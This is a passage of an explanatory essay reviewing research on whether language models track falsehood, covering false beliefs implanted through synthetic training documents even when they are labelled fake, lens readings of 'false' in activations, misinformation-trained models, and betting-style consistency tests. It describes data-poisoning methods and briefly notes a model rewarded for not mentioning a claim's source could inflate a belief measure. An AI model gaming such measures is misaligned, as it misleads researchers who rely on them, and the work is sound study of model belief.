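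In the gravity example, the trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The Eiffel Tower questions test for this kind of mismatch between what a model says about a claim and how it reasons. Perhaps the request to find errors led the model to recall the textbook law, while ordinary physics problems led it to use what it had learned in the newer training.

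### Documents marked as false

None of this shows that the models fail to track truth, because they were in the same position as the woman with the forged newspapers. But Slocum and colleagues also ran a version in which they labeled the forged documents as forgeries.

The researchers began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also identified which details were false. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily recognised that they were false. But training on the marked documents still implanted the claims. For three of the four categories of claim, the notices had little or no effect. More conspicuous wording, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't help either.

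The notices weakened the effect only for the egregious claims. They made hardly any difference for claims a reader can't check, such as how Roman concrete repairs itself. A careful reader would show the opposite pattern. She already knows enough to reject an inverse cube law without a notice, so she would need notices most for the claims she can't check.

The training procedure helps explain this, because it rewards the model for predicting "450" in each document, whatever the notice says. The model could learn to predict "450" after a notice and "350" everywhere else, but it could also learn to predict "450" everywhere. Almost nothing in the training text would penalise that, because nearly every passage about baking temperatures came with a notice.

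Models can learn the narrower rule under some conditions. In another version, the researchers trained on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false claims was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but didn't change its ordinary answers.

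The experiment doesn't show that the models misunderstood "false" when they read it, because a model can understand a label and still fail to learn from it. When a model reads a marked document and answers a question about it, the notice can affect the answer. In training, a procedure outside the model adjusts its weights to fit the text, whether or not the model would judge the text to be true.

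This experiment casts doubt on how much models learn from the labels in their training text, because the model learned the claim and the label had little effect. Fact-checking columns may teach models more about which claims are false, because they usually give the correct fact and reject the false claim repeatedly. The documents in this experiment gave a single notice that the claim was false, then supported it in detail. Researchers could test this explanation by putting "false" and the true temperature beside every mention of the claim.

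### The word "false" in the activations

A model might represent a claim as false internally without writing the word "false". Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for this in Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the activations in a middle layer affect the final layer and uses this to list the ten tokens those activations favour most. They then counted how many of the ten were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken".

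They took the count just after the model had read a statement in a marked part of its prompt, and averaged it over the middle layers:

| Model | Statement | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents that assume one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents that assume one false claim | False claims implanted in other copies | 0.324 |
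| Trained to accept any claim in the marked part | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept any claim in the marked part | True | 0.010 |

The original model's activations favoured about one such word in every two lists for false statements and almost none for true statements. Unlike a truth probe, the lens isn't trained on statements that people have labelled true or false. The two middle rows are the most informative because they show that after a model had learned a false claim, the words almost disappeared for that claim but still came up for other false claims, so the training hadn't simply suppressed them.

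The commentary explanation could also explain the lens result, because the lens measures a leaning towards certain words. A passage that people usually call false would make the word "false" more likely, and the lens would detect this before the model wrote anything. But the lens result is also linked to behaviour. The original model stuck to a false claim through two rounds of objections in only 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% to 55% for the models trained to accept claims from the prompt, whose activations showed few of these words.

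The link is weaker for individual claims. In one of the trained models, the model tended to maintain claims less well under objections when they produced more of the words (rank correlation −0.37). The other model showed no clear relation.

The researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, so a low count could also mean that training had changed the activations too much for the lens to work. They fitted a new lens to each trained model and got similar results. But the trained models also showed fewer of these words for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, with the average falling from 1.74 to about 0.3. The models may have become less critical of prompts in general.

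Sutradhar and Roger are most cautious about a model they rewarded for acting on a claim without mentioning, even in its written reasoning, that the claim came from the prompt. Their main measure of belief counts these same responses, so the model could score higher by learning not to mention the prompt, without believing the claim any more firmly. Likewise, if developers reward a chatbot for calling well-known errors false, each "False" becomes weaker evidence of how the chatbot would use that claim elsewhere.

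### Answers that don't carry over to decisions

In the experiments on cakes, the models mostly used a claim in line with their direct answers about it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found a large gap between direct answers and use. The researchers trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained comparison copies on true ones. The models trained on false statements preferred the false capital to the true one as the ending of simple sentences about the country in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

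The researchers then had the models play a guessing game. A board showed eight cities, and the model answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule picked the city that best fit the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the truthfully trained copies.

Part of this gap comes from the rule. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so apart from ties, the false capital beats the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it. In the smallest model, a single answer favoured the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. If the four answers were independent, the chance of at least three favouring it would be

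4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21.

The rule therefore turns a moderate leaning into an occasional wrong choice. But the same model preferred the false capital every time when completing a sentence, so most of the gap was there before the rule applied. The game also tests how the model answers differently worded questions, not its own choices, since the rule determines each choice.

The training text may explain why this gap was so much larger than in the cake experiments. The models had learned the false capitals from short statements much like the sentences in the direct test, so they may have learned little more than how to complete those sentences. Slocum and colleagues found that training on more varied documents barely changed a model's direct answers but made it much more likely to use the claim in other tasks. If "false" works the same way, a model could learn to call a claim false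 from one standard phrase in fact-checking columns without connecting that verdict to anything else.

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to reverse the effect of the false capitals by training the models further on the true ones. In one experiment, the models then preferred the true capitals in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same further training. The models that had learned them picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and their answers to the game's questions had become nearly random. The experiment shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct decision, but it doesn't show that a hidden belief in the false capital survived.

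A case from real misinformation is closer to that. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the figure 183. When the researchers changed the number in the training text to 24 but kept the words "arrests for arson", the models still asserted the arrests in 58.3% of responses.

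Asking a model whether "Police arrested 183 people for arson" is true or false can miss much of what it has learned. The model might call the sentence false because of the number but still repeat the rest of the story. Follow-up questions therefore need to test each part of a claim.

### Betting on a statement and its negation

Verdicts can also conflict with one another. Suppose a model gives "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "It is not the case that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" a probability of 0.4. Suppose also that a bettor uses these probabilities as prices and buys a ticket on each statement that pays 1 if the statement is true. The bettor would pay 1.2 and get back 1, losing 0.2 wherever the tower is. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

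Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes measuring understanding by how little a bettor could gain in this way. He tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and decided beforehand that a median loss below 0.05 would be too small to matter. All four models had median losses below that threshold, ranging from about 0 to 0.024.

Some parts of the results showed larger conflicts than the overall median, but these findings are more tentative because he divided up the results afterwards. For statements and their negations, the smallest model had a median loss of 0.472, out of a maximum of 0.5, with Russian yes-or-no questions. The largest had losses of 0.038 with those questions and 0.105 with English true-or-false questions. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capitals, but its median loss was above 0.4 on which of two mountains is higher or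 which of two rivers is longer. Its verdicts conflicted most on subjects where it was uncertain of the facts.

Dragonevskiy also gives a reason why predicting text would make a model's verdicts depend on how a user asks. Suppose half of all writers say that one river is longer than another, and the other half deny it. If 80% of the first group write formally and 80% of the second write casually, the best prediction for this text gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one. More text of the same kind wouldn't change that. Style helps predict which group a writer in the training text belongs to, even though a user's style is no evidence of which river is longer. This supports the commentary explanation for models with only pretraining, though post-training could reduce the effect.

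Like the probe that learned without labels, a model can be consistent without tracking the truth. Dragonevskiy found that the largest model gave most statements a probability close to 0 or 1, so some of its consistency probably came from overconfidence. When he trained a small model to avoid the losses but didn't also reward it for accurate probabilities on known facts, about half the runs went wrong. Some gave every statement a probability of one half, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts.

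Dragonevskiy trained models to give accurate probabilities to statements and to their negations, formed with "it is not the case that". The models did about as well when he replaced that phrase with the Russian for "it is false that", which the training hadn't included (median losses of 0.118 and 0.128). So they could connect "false" with "not" to some extent, though both losses were well above zero.

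### People who don't act on their verdicts

If a model calls a claim false but then reasons as if it were true, that is evidence that no single judgement of falsehood underlies everything it writes. But people do this too, and we don't conclude that they misunderstand the word "false". A woman who keeps her watch five minutes fast knows that the time it shows is false, yet she hurries when she looks at it. Tian and Rizoiu cite misinformation research in which readers found it especially hard to give up a false account of what caused an event, even after a correction.

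A gap can also arise simply because the model answered a different question from the one the tester meant, as some models did in KaBLE when users asked about their own beliefs. Or, like the copywriter, the model may have treated the task as a piece of writing.

It matters more whether the gap between what the model says and how it reasons closes when someone points it out. The woman with the fast watch will subtract five minutes if a friend asks whether she really has to run. Testers could take the model that learned the inverse cube law, show it its own criticism of the law, and then give it another physics problem. If it switched to the inverse square law, its verdict could guide its reasoning when both were in the same conversation. If it kept using the inverse cube law, its "False" would be a poor guide to how it reasons about gravity.
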